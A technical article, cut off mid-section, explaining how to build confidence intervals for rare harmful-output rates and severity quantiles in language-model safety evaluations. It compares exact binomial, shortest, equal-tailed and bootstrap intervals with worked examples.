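# Confidence intervals for rare failure rates and high quantiles in AI evaluation

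## What is being estimated, and what a confidence interval promises

AI developers and outside researchers evaluate language models by sending them prompts and labelling each response as acceptable or not. Some of the behaviours they most want to measure are very rare. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred thousand responses, a test of ordinary size will usually contain no example of it. A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from such a test is. It is a range of values for the unknown quantity, calculated by a rule whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. The textbook rule, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works well for common events but can fail badly for rare ones, so statisticians have developed other intervals for them.

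An evaluator collects 1,000 responses and finds 1 failure. The failure rate is the probability that one trial, here one response, shows the unwanted behaviour. The estimate, which is the single best guess from the data, is 0.1%. But a model with a true rate of 0.5% would produce one failure or none in 4% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 0.01% would produce at least one failure in about 10% of them. These two rates differ by a factor of 50, yet a single failure is weak evidence against either.

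### Rates, single queries and tails

The evaluator also has to decide which quantity the interval estimates. A failure rate averages over two sources of chance, which prompt arrives and how the model responds to it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently twice. For a fixed prompt, only the response is random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour. The failure rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities over all the prompts that the model might receive.

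An average can hide a few very bad cases. The natural measure for those is a high quantile, the value that only a small stated fraction of cases exceeds. The cases may be queries ranked by elicitation probability, or responses ranked by a severity score from a judge (a model, program or person). To estimate a rate, the evaluator fixes a threshold of badness and measures how often responses cross it. Estimating a quantile reverses this by finding the threshold that responses cross with a given frequency. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Lehmann and Paromau, 2026) formally defines the quantile at level u as the smallest value x for which the probability of a result no larger than x is at least u. The paper adds that more extreme levels need more observations. In a sample of 1,000 responses, only one, on average, lies above the 99.9th percentile.

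Two models can have the same failure rate but very different tails. Suppose both receive the same 1,000 queries, each equally often. Model A has a 0.1% chance of failing on each query. Model B never fails on 998 of the queries and fails half the time on the other 2. Both have a failure rate of 0.1%, but the 99.9th percentile of elicitation probability is 0.1% for A and 50% for B. At the 99th percentile, B looks safer because its value is zero, while A's is still 0.1%. Someone who sends B one of its two bad queries ten times is almost certain to see a failure, whereas sending A any query ten times gives only about a 1% chance of seeing one.

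If the evaluator draws a query at random for each of 1,000 responses, the number of failures has the same distribution under A and B, so no analysis of that number alone can tell them apart. If the evaluator instead sends each query once, B can produce at most 2 failures and A can produce more. The uncertainty therefore depends on whether the target is this list of prompts or the wider population behind it. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, choose the narrower target when they compare versions of a model. Their standard errors hold the prompts and the judge's scores fixed and cover only the randomness of generation, so they don't measure uncertainty about prompts outside the list.

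The gap between rate and tail also appears in real models. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of safety tests, on Qwen 2.5 7B 5 times, then 150 times in a separate run. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe responses in the first run, 790 had at least one in the second. Five responses per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the overall rate well, but they missed many of the prompts that could produce an unsafe response.

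Sampling more responses per request can even reveal differences between models that look equal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models. When each model always took its most probable next word, giving one fixed response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. With this many responses, the results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly flagged, on average, one in 10,000 harmless responses would mark about 63% of the requests even if every response were harmless.

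### Why very small rates matter

Jones and colleagues give two reasons why a model can fail in deployment after a test with no failures. Deployment prompts may differ from test prompts, and there are vastly more of them. The second reason is enough on its own. If the true rate is 1 failure in 100,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses will contain no failures 99 times in 100. The journalist Kantrowitz reported in *OpenAI* that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026. If each user received one response a week, the same rate would mean 12,000 failures a week.

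Angell and colleagues give a smaller example in which a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce an average of one such output a day. In a footnote, they treat this average as if it were the chance of seeing at least one. The two are close only when the average is well below 1. Here the chance of at least one harmful output on any given day is 63%.

Even large tests cannot measure the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect Deployment Simulation, its method for predicting how often unwanted behaviour will occur in use, to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The situations in which a failure would do most harm can also be rare. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes messages the model handles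 well, so bad responses to such messages must be rarer still. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain no messages with these signs about nine times out of ten.

According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), underestimates can miss real failure modes, while overestimates raise false alarms or misdirect auditing effort. When events are rare, the two errors are also not equally likely.

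### Why the estimates are skewed

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the evaluator repeats the 1,000-response test many times. About 37% of the repetitions will have no failures, 37% will have one, 18% two, 6% three and 2% four or more. This spread of results over repeated tests is the sampling distribution of the estimate, and its standard deviation is the standard error. For a rate p and n independent trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.1% here, as large as the rate itself.

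The distribution is also lopsided. An estimate can fall short of the truth by at most 0.1 percentage points, because a rate cannot be negative, but it can overshoot by several times that. Skewness measures this asymmetry as the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long right tail.

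For rare failures the skewness follows from a short calculation. A single trial has variance p(1 − p) and an average cubed deviation of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). Both quantities add up over independent trials, so the number of failures in n trials has skewness

(1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, 1 − 2p and 1 − p are nearly 1, and the expression is approximately 1/√λ, where λ = np is the expected number of failures. This is the skewness of the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. Under this model, the probability of k failures is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, calls the Poisson approximation very effective for very small p. Dividing the count by n to get a rate doesn't change the skewness.

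| Expected failures | Skewness | Standard error as a share of the true rate | Chance of an estimate two or more standard errors too low | Chance of one two or more too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 32% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

A normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve behind the rule of two standard errors, would put 2.3% in each of the last two columns. The Poisson count comes close to that at 100 expected failures but is far from it at 1. The shape depends on the expected number of failures, so the count from a million responses is as skewed as the count from a thousand if the expected number is one in both cases.

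### Coverage, and intervals as collections of tests

Coverage is how often, over repeated evaluations, a procedure's intervals contain the true value. The nominal level is the coverage its users claim, which can differ greatly from the actual coverage. In the evaluation with 1 failure, two standard errors on either side give a range from −0.1% to 0.3%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The problem is worse when the test finds no failures, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. If the true rate is 0.1%, this happens in 37% of tests, so the actual coverage is 63% when the nominal level is about 95%. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate are too low.

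A sounder way to construct a confidence interval is to run a hypothesis test on every possible rate. We reject a rate if a count as low as the observed one, or as high, would be too improbable were that the true rate. The confidence interval is the set of rates we don't reject.

Suppose a test finds 1 failure in 1,000 responses, and candidate failure rates are rejected at the 2.5% level on each side. A rate of 1% is rejected as too high, because it would produce one failure or none in only 0.05% of tests. A rate of 0.5% is kept, because it would do so in 4% of tests. The upper limit is 0.56%, the rate at which this probability is exactly 2.5%. A rate of 0.001% is rejected as too low, because it would produce at least one failure in only 1% of tests, and the lower limit is 0.0025%. The interval therefore runs from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180, and extends nearly five times as far above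 the estimate of 0.1% as below it. Dividing the combined 5% differently between the two sides gives intervals of other shapes and lengths.

A two-sided interval has both a lower and an upper limit. Often only the worst case matters, and the evaluator can then use the whole 5% error allowance to rule out high candidate values. This gives a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is 0.47% in this example.

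Scholz proves that these bounds have at least their nominal coverage whatever the true rate is. They often have more, because counts are whole numbers and the rejection probabilities cannot all equal their target exactly. At a true rate of 0.1%, the two-sided interval covers the true rate 98% of the time. For accidents and defects, Scholz accepts the longer intervals and treats the extra coverage as a precaution.

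### What 95% does not mean

The 95% refers to the procedure's chance, before the data are collected, of producing an interval that contains the true rate. Once computed, a particular interval either contains the true rate or does not, so the theory does not support saying that the true rate lies between 0.0025% and 0.56% with probability 95%. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) call this mistake the fundamental confidence fallacy. They quote Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, on whether the probability applies to an interval already computed: "The answer is obviously in the negative".

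Their simplest illustration is a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a mean from two observations. If the first observation is larger, the interval is the whole number line; otherwise it is empty. Its coverage is exactly 50%, but anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the mean. The two-standard-error interval after a test without failures is nearly as bad. It contains only 0%, so an evaluator who believes the model can fail at all will conclude that the interval excludes the true rate.

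Under the more modest reading in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), values inside the interval are more compatible with the data than values outside it, provided every assumption behind the calculation holds. Morey and colleagues doubt even that an interval contains the reasonable values, since some valid procedures produce intervals that exclude almost all of them. For the interval from 0.0025% to 0.56%, though, the modest reading is safe enough, because anyone can check that each excluded rate would make the observed count improbable. The more serious limit is that the calculation assumes independent trials, correct labels and prompts that represent the intended population, and the 95% does not account for violations of these assumptions.

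Training does not reliably prevent the misreading. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, including researchers and teachers of statistics. Rare failures add another source of confusion because, as Scholz points out, a statement such as "below 0.47% with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The 0.47% is an upper bound on the chance that a future response fails, and the 95% is how often tests like this one produce a correct bound.

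Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% credible interval from Bayesian statistics has a 95% probability of containing the rate, given a prior. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible rates before the test. Bayesian statistics updates it with the data, and the credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the updated probability. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 1 failure in 1,000 responses gives a 95% credible interval from 0.024% to 0.56%. Its upper limit is nearly the same as the confidence interval's, but its lower limit is about ten times higher.

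The drawback of a credible interval is that it depends on the prior. Suppose the evaluator also counts 10,000 failure-free responses from an earlier version of the model as if they came from the current one. The credible interval then runs from 0.002% to 0.05%, and its upper limit is one eleventh of what it was. With 100 failures in 100,000 responses, the same change of prior would lower the limits by only about 9%.

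## Symmetric, equal-tailed and shortest intervals for skewed estimates

The exact interval for 1 failure in 1,000 responses extends nearly five times as far above the estimate as below it. Whether an interval that follows the skewness of the data in this way is also shorter than a symmetric one with the same coverage depends on how the evaluator sets its two arms, the distances from the estimate to each end. A symmetric interval has arms of equal length. An equal-tailed 95% interval has arms just long enough that the true value lies above the interval in 2.5% of tests and below it in 2.5%. A shortest interval has the least length possible for its coverage and may divide its misses between the two sides in any way.

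For a skewed estimate, equal-tailed and shortest intervals are both asymmetric. The shortest interval is sure to be shorter than the symmetric one, but the equal-tailed interval can be longer. For severity scores, the shortest interval is shorter because it misses mostly on one side, where the true value is worse than the interval suggests.

### Five severity scores

Suppose a judge scores the severity of five outputs, and the scores follow an exponential distribution, a common model for quantities with many small values and a few large ones. The evaluator wants a 95% interval for the mean severity, θ. Let G be the sum of the five scores divided by θ. G is a pivot, meaning that its distribution is the same for every θ. Here it is a gamma distribution with density x⁴e^(−x)/24. The sum is five times the sample mean m, so θ = 5m/G. Any two limits a < b that contain G in 95% of tests therefore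 give a 95% interval for θ, from 5m/b to 5m/a.

For the equal-tailed interval, a is 1.62 and b is 10.24, because G falls below 1.62 in 2.5% of tests and above 10.24 in another 2.5%. The interval runs from 0.49 to 3.08 sample means. A symmetric interval with 95% coverage extends 1.54 sample means on each side of the sample mean, so its lower limit is −0.54. A mean severity cannot be negative, so the evaluator can raise this limit to zero without losing coverage. For the shortest interval, a is 1.94 and b is 13.62. The table gives all three intervals in units of the sample mean and repeats the calculation for 100 scores.

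| Scores | Interval | Limits | Length | True mean above the interval | True mean below the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Equal-tailed | 0.49 to 3.08 | 2.59 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | Symmetric, cut off at zero | 0 to 2.54 | 2.54 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 5 | Shortest | 0.37 to 2.57 | 2.21 | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 100 | Equal-tailed | 0.83 to 1.23 | 0.399 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Symmetric | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.401 | 4.1% | 0.9% |
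| 100 | Shortest | 0.82 to 1.21 | 0.396 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

With five scores, the shortest interval is 15% shorter than the equal-tailed one and 13% shorter than the symmetric one. The equal-tailed interval is slightly longer than the symmetric one only because of the cut at zero. Without the cut, the symmetric interval has length 3.08 and the equal-tailed one is 16% shorter. With 100 scores, the three lengths are within about 1% of each other, but the misses are still unevenly divided. The choice of interval therefore makes a useful difference to length only in small samples, but it affects the balance of misses even in quite large ones.

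The mean of n exponential scores has skewness 2/√n, which is 0.89 for five scores and 0.20 for 100. A failure count has the same skewness when the expected number of failures is n/4, which is 1.25 for five scores and 25 for 100. The five-score rows therefore resemble a test with about one expected failure.

These comparisons are fair because every interval has exactly 95% coverage. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.12 to 1.88 when the standard error comes from the exponential model. Its length of 1.75 is shorter than that of every five-score interval in the table, but it covers the true mean in only 87% of tests. *Comparison of Confidence Interval Estimators* (Minkah and de Wet, 2017) describes the usual remedy, calibration, which adjusts each procedure's nominal level until its actual coverage is 95%. Comparing procedures by length alone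 makes sense only after this adjustment.

### The rule for the shortest interval

*Lengths and expected lengths of confidence intervals* (2019), a set of UW-Madison lecture notes, gives a rule for finding the shortest interval. Let T be an estimate of θ and U a positive measure of its spread, such as its standard error. Suppose that (T − θ)/U is a pivot whose density f has a single peak. If the pivot falls between a and b with 95% probability, then T − bU to T − aU is a 95% confidence interval for θ, with length (b − a)U. The shortest such interval has f(a) = f(b), with the peak between a and b.

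The shortest interval with a given coverage has equal probability density at both ends. If the density were higher at one end, shifting the interval slightly towards that end would add more probability than it removed, without changing its length. The evaluator could then trim the interval back to its original coverage, which would make it shorter.

When f is symmetric, equal densities mean that a = −b, so the shortest interval is also symmetric and equal-tailed. This holds for the normal distribution and for Student's t, which most textbook intervals for a mean use. For skewed estimates, the three intervals differ.

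The rule changes when θ is a scale parameter, meaning that the pivot is the ratio T/θ, as in the severity example, where T is the sum of the scores. The interval runs from T/b to T/a, so its length is T(1/a − 1/b). Lowering a by a small amount ε adds f(a)ε to the coverage and Tε/a² to the length. The coverage gained per unit of length is therefore proportional to a²f(a), and at the other end it is proportional to b²f(b). If x²f(x) has a single peak, the shortest interval has a²f(a) = b²f(b). For five exponential scores, x²f(x) is proportional to x⁶e^(−x), which is about 7.7 at both 1.94 and 13.62.

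The factor x² pushes the misses to one side. Raising b from its equal-tailed value of 10.24 to 13.62 moves the lower limit only from 0.49 to 0.37, but it removes nine tenths of the misses on that side. The evaluator can then allow almost all of the 5% misses at the other end, where raising a from 1.62 to 1.94 brings the upper limit down from 3.08 to 2.57, so the interval is shorter overall.

In another of UW-Madison's examples, the shortest interval misses on only one side. Suppose severity scores are equally likely to take any value between zero and an unknown maximum. The shortest 95% interval for the maximum starts at the largest observed score and, for five scores, ends at 1.82 times that score. The true maximum can't be below the largest observed score, so when the interval misses, the true maximum is always above its upper end. The equal-tailed interval from the same data runs from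 1.005 to 2.09 times the largest score and is about a third longer.

### Expected length and false values

In most problems, no procedure gives the shortest interval for every possible sample. Statisticians then compare expected lengths, the averages over repeated tests. Pratt's theorem connects expected length with the hypothesis tests behind an interval. If C is the interval and θ the true value, then

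E[length of C] = ∫ P(θ′ is in C) dθ′,

where the integral runs over all false values θ′. The proof takes one step. The length of an interval is the integral, over every possible value, of a function that is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. Taking the average over samples and exchanging the order of averaging and integration gives the formula. (The true value is a single point, so leaving it out makes no difference.)

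A procedure with a short expected length therefore has a low total probability of including false values. But this total gives equal weight to equal stretches of the scale, which matters for severity. False values below the true mean θ lie between zero and θ, while those above it have no upper limit, so excluding high false values shortens the interval more.

The effect is large with five exponentially distributed scores. A value three times the true mean falls inside the shortest interval in 31% of tests and inside the equal-tailed interval in 46%. A value 0.4 times the true mean falls inside the shortest interval in 63% of tests and inside the equal-tailed interval in 39%. The shortest interval is therefore better at excluding overestimates, which cause false alarms, but worse at excluding underestimates, which give false reassurance.

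Pratt's formula also shows how guessing the true value in advance can shorten an interval. Suppose an estimate has a normal distribution with a known standard error. For each candidate value, the evaluator can use the test most likely to reject it if the guess is right. The resulting interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and further if needed to include the guess. It still covers the true value at least 95% of the time. If the guess is right, the expected length is 3.33 standard errors, against 3.92 for the usual interval. If the guess is wrong by three standard errors, the expected length is 4.69. An evaluator who guessed that a model was safe would get short intervals for safe models and long ones for dangerous models.

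### The side on which the misses fall

If a judge's scores measure harm, an interval entirely below the true mean understates the danger, and one entirely above it leads to unnecessary caution. With five scores, the shortest 95% interval is entirely below the true mean in 4.8% of tests and entirely above it in 0.2%. Its upper limit, 2.57, is close to the one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.54. Anyone who assumes a 2.5% chance of missing on each side will put the chance of understating the danger at about half its actual value.

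The choice between two valid 95% intervals can change a decision. Suppose a developer releases a model only if the upper limit for its mean severity is below 2.8, and five scores average 1. The model passes with the shortest interval, whose upper limit is 2.57, but fails with the equal-tailed interval, whose upper limit is 3.08.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, rejects shortest intervals. He argues that almost all statistical findings are ultimately one-sided, so too few misses on one side cannot make up for too many on the other. By this standard, an accurate 95% interval misses 2.5% of the time on each side, and he calls it "statistical malpractice" to deliberately trade misses between the sides for a shorter interval. His argument is persuasive for safety evaluations, because someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous needs a reliable upper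 limit, and an interval's length is a poor guide to that. Length matters to a reader who wants to locate the true value as closely as possible.

The objection applies equally to the symmetric interval. All of its misses are on the dangerous side with five scores, and four fifths of them are with 100 scores. If only the upper limit matters, a one-sided bound makes the error on that side explicit.

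### Length depends on the scale

The shortest interval also depends on the scale on which the evaluator measures its length. UW-Madison gives the example of a standard deviation and its square, the variance. They contain the same information, but taking square roots of the limits of the shortest interval for the variance does not give the shortest interval for the standard deviation.

A similar choice arises with failure rates. Suppose an evaluator samples responses until the fifth failure and records the gap, in responses, before each one. For rare failures these five gaps are approximately exponential, and the estimated failure rate is one divided by the average gap. The shortest 95% interval for the mean gap runs from 0.37 to 2.57 times the average, which converts to 0.39 to 2.72 times the estimated failure rate. But the shortest 95% interval for the rate itself runs from 0.24 to 1.89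 times the estimated rate.

The two intervals also err in opposite directions. The true rate lies above the interval based on gaps in only 0.2% of tests, but above the interval based on rates in 4.2%. With shortest intervals, the choice between reporting "responses per failure" and "failures per response" therefore affects how often the result is falsely reassuring, which it should not. Equal-tailed intervals avoid this problem because converting the limits of the interval for the gap gives exactly the interval for the rate, 0.32 to 2.05, which misses on each side in 2.5% of tests.

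Rare failure rates are often uncertain by a factor of several, so a logarithmic scale is a natural choice. On that scale, a symmetric interval of half-width h multiplies and divides the estimate by the same factor, e^h. Its length as a share of the estimate is

e^h − e^(−h) = 2 sinh(h) = 2h + h³/3 + …,

which always exceeds 2h, the length of an ordinary symmetric interval with half-width h. For h = 0.2, the relative lengths are 0.403 and 0.4. For h = 1 they are 2.35 and 2, and for h = 2 they are 7.25 and 4.

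The same half-width gives different coverage on the two scales, so comparing lengths at equal half-width does not show that log-scale intervals are longer than necessary. With five exponential scores, a log-scale interval needs h = 0.954 for 95% coverage. It runs from 0.39 to 2.60 times the estimate, and its length of 2.21 is within 0.2% of the shortest possible. The ordinary symmetric interval with the same half-width runs from 0.05 to 1.95. Its length is only 1.91, but it covers the true mean in only 88% of tests. Although the log-scale interval is symmetric on the log scale, its misses are unbalanced, with the true mean above it in 4.6% of tests and below it in 0.4%.

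### Why two-sided coverage looks better than it is

A symmetric interval can have almost exactly its nominal coverage while both of its limits are badly placed. The reason lies in an expansion by the statistician Peter Hall, which Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals*, rederives. Take an upper limit for a mean, z standard errors above the estimate. Its nominal coverage is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. For n independent observations with skewness γ, the actual coverage is lower by about

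γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n),

where φ is the normal density. For a 97.5% limit, z is 1.96 and the shortfall is 0.085γ/√n.

The formula depends on z only through z² and φ(z), so it gives the same value at z = −1.96 (the lower limit) as at z = 1.96 (the upper limit). Positive skewness therefore makes both limits too low. The true mean lies above the upper limit too often and below the lower limit too rarely, by equal amounts, so the two errors cancel in the total miss rate.

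What remains is much smaller, because it shrinks like 1/n and not like 1/√n. For the two-sided 95% interval based on Student's t, Owen finds that the coverage differs from 95% by approximately

0.117(0.14κ − 2.12γ²)/n,

where the kurtosis κ measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. Exponential scores have γ = 2 and κ = 6. With 100 scores, the overall coverage is then about 94.1%, which few people would worry about. But the skewness term moves 1.7 percentage points of misses from one side to the other, so the true mean lies above the interval in roughly 4.6% of tests and below it in 1.3%.

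The two standards also require very different sample sizes. A rule by Boos and Hughes-Oliver, which Owen cites in his later paper on bootstrap intervals, requires (5.66γ)² observations for two-sided coverage of at least 94%, or 128 for exponential data. Hesterberg instead requires the interval to miss on each side between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time, and finds that this takes about 5,000 observations for exponential data.

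These requirements can be expressed as numbers of failures. If each response is scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the skewness of the scores is about 1/√p when the failure rate p is tiny. The rule for 94% two-sided coverage then becomes n = 32/p, or 32 expected failures, and Hesterberg's standard becomes about 1,150, even before allowing for the jumps in coverage that whole-number counts cause. An evaluation with 50 failures could therefore report a symmetric interval whose overall coverage is nearly right but whose upper limit falls below the true failure rate much more than 2.5% of the time.

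### Bootstrap intervals and the long tail

With exponential scores, the evaluator could calculate the exact distribution of the pivot. Usually the shape of the data is unknown, and the bootstrap is a common substitute. The evaluator draws many new samples of the same size from the observed data, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate for each. The simplest interval, the percentile interval, contains the middle 95% of the recomputed estimates. For the bootstrap t interval (also called percentile-t), the evaluator instead recomputes the t statistic, which is the distance from the estimate to the value being estimated, in standard errors, and uses the percentiles of the results in place of 1.96. BCa uses the recomputed estimates themselves, but changes which percentiles serve as endpoints to correct for bias and for a standard error that changes with the true value.

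Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, compared seven bootstrap methods and judged bootstrap t and BCa the most promising. Some of the others produced serious errors in coverage and in the position of the limits. For one-sided limits, bootstrap t and BCa reduce the coverage error from order 1/√n to order 1/n by estimating and correcting for skewness. Their equal-tailed two-sided intervals have coverage errors of order 1/n, the same as the standard interval. Their advantage is therefore in where the limits lie, which two-sided coverage alone doesn't show. Hall also developed "shortest" bootstrap intervals, which supports the preference for short intervals that Hesterberg condemns.

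Methods with the same error order can still perform very differently. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, tested several of them on 10,000 simulated samples of ten exponential observations with a true mean of 1. The standard Student's t interval had an average length of 1.33 and covered the mean 90.0% of the time. BCa averaged 1.17 with 87.7% coverage, and bootstrap t averaged 1.87 with 94.2%. An evaluator who knew that the data were exponential could use the exact equal-tailed interval, which has an average length of 1.50 and 95% coverage. Without that knowledge, the evaluator gets a longer interval or lower coverage, and here the bootstrap t interval is both longer than the exact one and slightly less likely to cover the mean.

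Owen found no accepted way to decide how much extra length to accept for a given gain in coverage. One established score is the interval's length plus a penalty that grows with the distance of each miss. An interval with 89.4% coverage scored best in this test, which Owen considered unreasonable when other methods reached 93% to 96%. Weighting the penalty more heavily would change the ranking, but the theory doesn't determine the right weight.

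DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, measure an interval's asymmetry by its shape, which is the distance from the estimate to the upper limit divided by the distance to the lower limit. A symmetric interval has shape 1. The interval for 1 failure in 1,000 responses has shape 4.7. For five exponential scores, the equal-tailed interval has shape 4.1 and the shortest interval has shape 2.5. DiCiccio and Efron think the most serious error of standard intervals is that their shape is always 1.

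Their main example uses immune-cell counts for 20 HIV patients before and after a year of treatment. The correlation between the two counts is 0.72, and the exact 90% interval under a normal model runs from 0.47 to 0.86. Its shape is 0.52 because an estimated correlation has its long tail on the low side. The standard interval, from 0.55 to 0.90, is shorter (0.35 against 0.39), but its lower limit is much too high. If the true correlation were 0.55, an estimate above 0.72 would occur 12% of the time, not the intended 5%. BCa matched the exact limits to two decimal places, and the user didn't have to derive them.

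Hesterberg argues that a correct interval for skewed data reaches further towards the long tail. A common mistake is to extend it further down instead, on the assumption that a few very large values have inflated the sample mean. A sample that happens to contain few large values has both a low mean and a low standard error, so the upper limit must be many standard errors above the mean to reach the true value. When a sample contains too many large values, the standard error is inflated too, so the lower limit needs to be fewer standard errors below the mean.

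Hesterberg gives the example of an estimate whose skewness is 2/3. The middle 90% of its sampling distribution extends 1.43 standard deviations below the true value and 1.81 above it. The correct 90% interval extends 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it. A percentile interval has the same asymmetry as the sampling distribution, which is in the right direction but far too small. In large samples, it makes about a third of the necessary correction.

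In his data on 1,664 repair times at the telephone company Verizon, the correction moves the interval upwards and makes it less than half a percent longer. The t interval extends 0.701 on each side of the mean, for a total length of 1.402, while the bootstrap t interval extends 0.646 below and 0.762 above, for a total of 1.408. Without the correction, the interval is too low 3.5% of the time, when the target is 2.5%. Reducing that excess from 1 percentage point to 0.25, a tenth of the target, would take about 16 times as much data.

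### The case for symmetric intervals

Symmetric intervals have an advantage in two-sided coverage. To build a 95% symmetric interval with the bootstrap, the evaluator uses the 95th percentile of the absolute values of the recomputed t statistics. According to *Higher Order Refinements by Bootstrap in Lasso and other Penalized Regression Methods* (2019), which cites Hall's 1988 work on symmetric intervals, their coverage error is of order 1/n² in most classical settings, compared with 1/n for equal-tailed bootstrap intervals.

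Romano and Wolf (2006), in *Improved Nonparametric Confidence Intervals in Time Series Regressions*, explain why symmetric intervals have more accurate coverage than equal-tailed ones. An equal-tailed interval needs two separate percentiles. Both depend on the skewness, and errors in the bootstrap's estimate of it leave a coverage error of order 1/n. A symmetric interval uses the distribution of the absolute distance, in which the skewness term cancels, so the bootstrap only has to estimate the smaller remaining terms.

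The same expansions show that the symmetric and equal-tailed intervals have almost the same length. To first order, skewness shifts both limits of an equal-tailed interval by the same amount, so its length does not change. With the exact percentiles of the t statistic, the equal-tailed 95% interval is shorter by about 0.08γ²/n of its length, which is 0.3% for 100 exponentially distributed scores. At the 90% level, the symmetric interval is shorter.

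Romano and Wolf also simulated regressions on time series of 64 observations to compare symmetric and equal-tailed bootstrap t intervals. In three versions of their simplest model, the symmetric interval covered the true coefficient in 94.3%, 94.3% and 95.2% of 2,000 repetitions, and the equal-tailed interval in 93.1%, 94.2% and 94.2%. Over all nine models, the symmetric interval's coverage was closer to 95% in six and further away in three. The random disturbances in these simulations came from normal distributions, which makes the estimated coefficients symmetric around the truth. The results therefore support symmetric intervals when estimates are not skewed, but do not show how the misses would split between the two sides for a skewed estimate.

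Student's t intervals can have more reliable coverage than bootstrap intervals when an estimate is close to symmetric. Owen describes a study of 2,400 numerical integration tasks, which counted a method as failing on a task if its actual coverage was clearly below 94%. The percentile bootstrap failed 1,698 times, bootstrap t 81 times and Student's t only 3 times. The estimates had heavy tails but little skewness, and in such cases Student's t often covers more than its nominal level.

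A symmetric interval is a sound choice when the estimate has little skewness, or when the reader cares only whether the interval contains the true value, not which side it misses on. Both conditions may well hold for a comparison of two models' average scores over thousands of prompts. An equal-tailed interval with a proper skewness correction is safer for a severity average dominated by a few extreme outputs, which meets neither condition.

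Bootstrap t cannot supply that correction when failures are very few. In the earlier example of 1 failure in 1,000 responses, about 37% of the resamples contain no failures. Their estimated standard error is zero, so their t statistic is negative infinity. Because this happens in far more than 2.5% of resamples, the upper limit of the bootstrap t interval is infinite. With k failures, the share of resamples without any is about e^(−k), which is 5.0% for three failures and 1.8% for four. The upper limit is therefore infinite until there are at least four failures, whereas an exact binomial interval has a usable upper limit even with none.

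## Intervals for a failure rate when a few failures are seen

The bootstrap t interval is unreliable with very few failures because it has to estimate the shape of the sampling distribution from the data. This estimate is unnecessary for a failure count if the trials are independent, because the count then has a binomial distribution, whose shape depends only on the number of trials and the failure rate. The evaluator can therefore test every candidate rate directly against the count. Statisticians commonly use five intervals for such counts, which nearly agree when a test finds hundreds of failures, but after a single failure their lower limits can differ by a factor of seven.

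### Five intervals for the same count

Let x be the number of failures in n responses, p̂ = x/n the estimated rate, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. The Wald interval is the textbook rule,

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

It calculates the standard error as if the estimate were the true rate.

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead. It keeps a rate p if the estimate lies within z√(p(1 − p)/n) of it. After 1 failure in 1,000 responses, for example, the standard error at a candidate rate of 0.5% is 0.22%, so the estimate of 0.1% is 1.8 standard errors away and the rate stays in. At 0.6% the estimate is 2.05 standard errors away and the rate drops out. Solving for the two rates exactly 1.96 standard errors away gives the limits

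(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(1 − p̂) + z²/4)) / (n + z²),

which are 0.018% and 0.56% in the example.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, called the "exact" interval in earlier sections, tests each candidate rate at the 2.5% level on each side. Scholz shows that a spreadsheet can compute both limits from the beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). With one failure, the lower limit is 1 − 0.975^(1/n).

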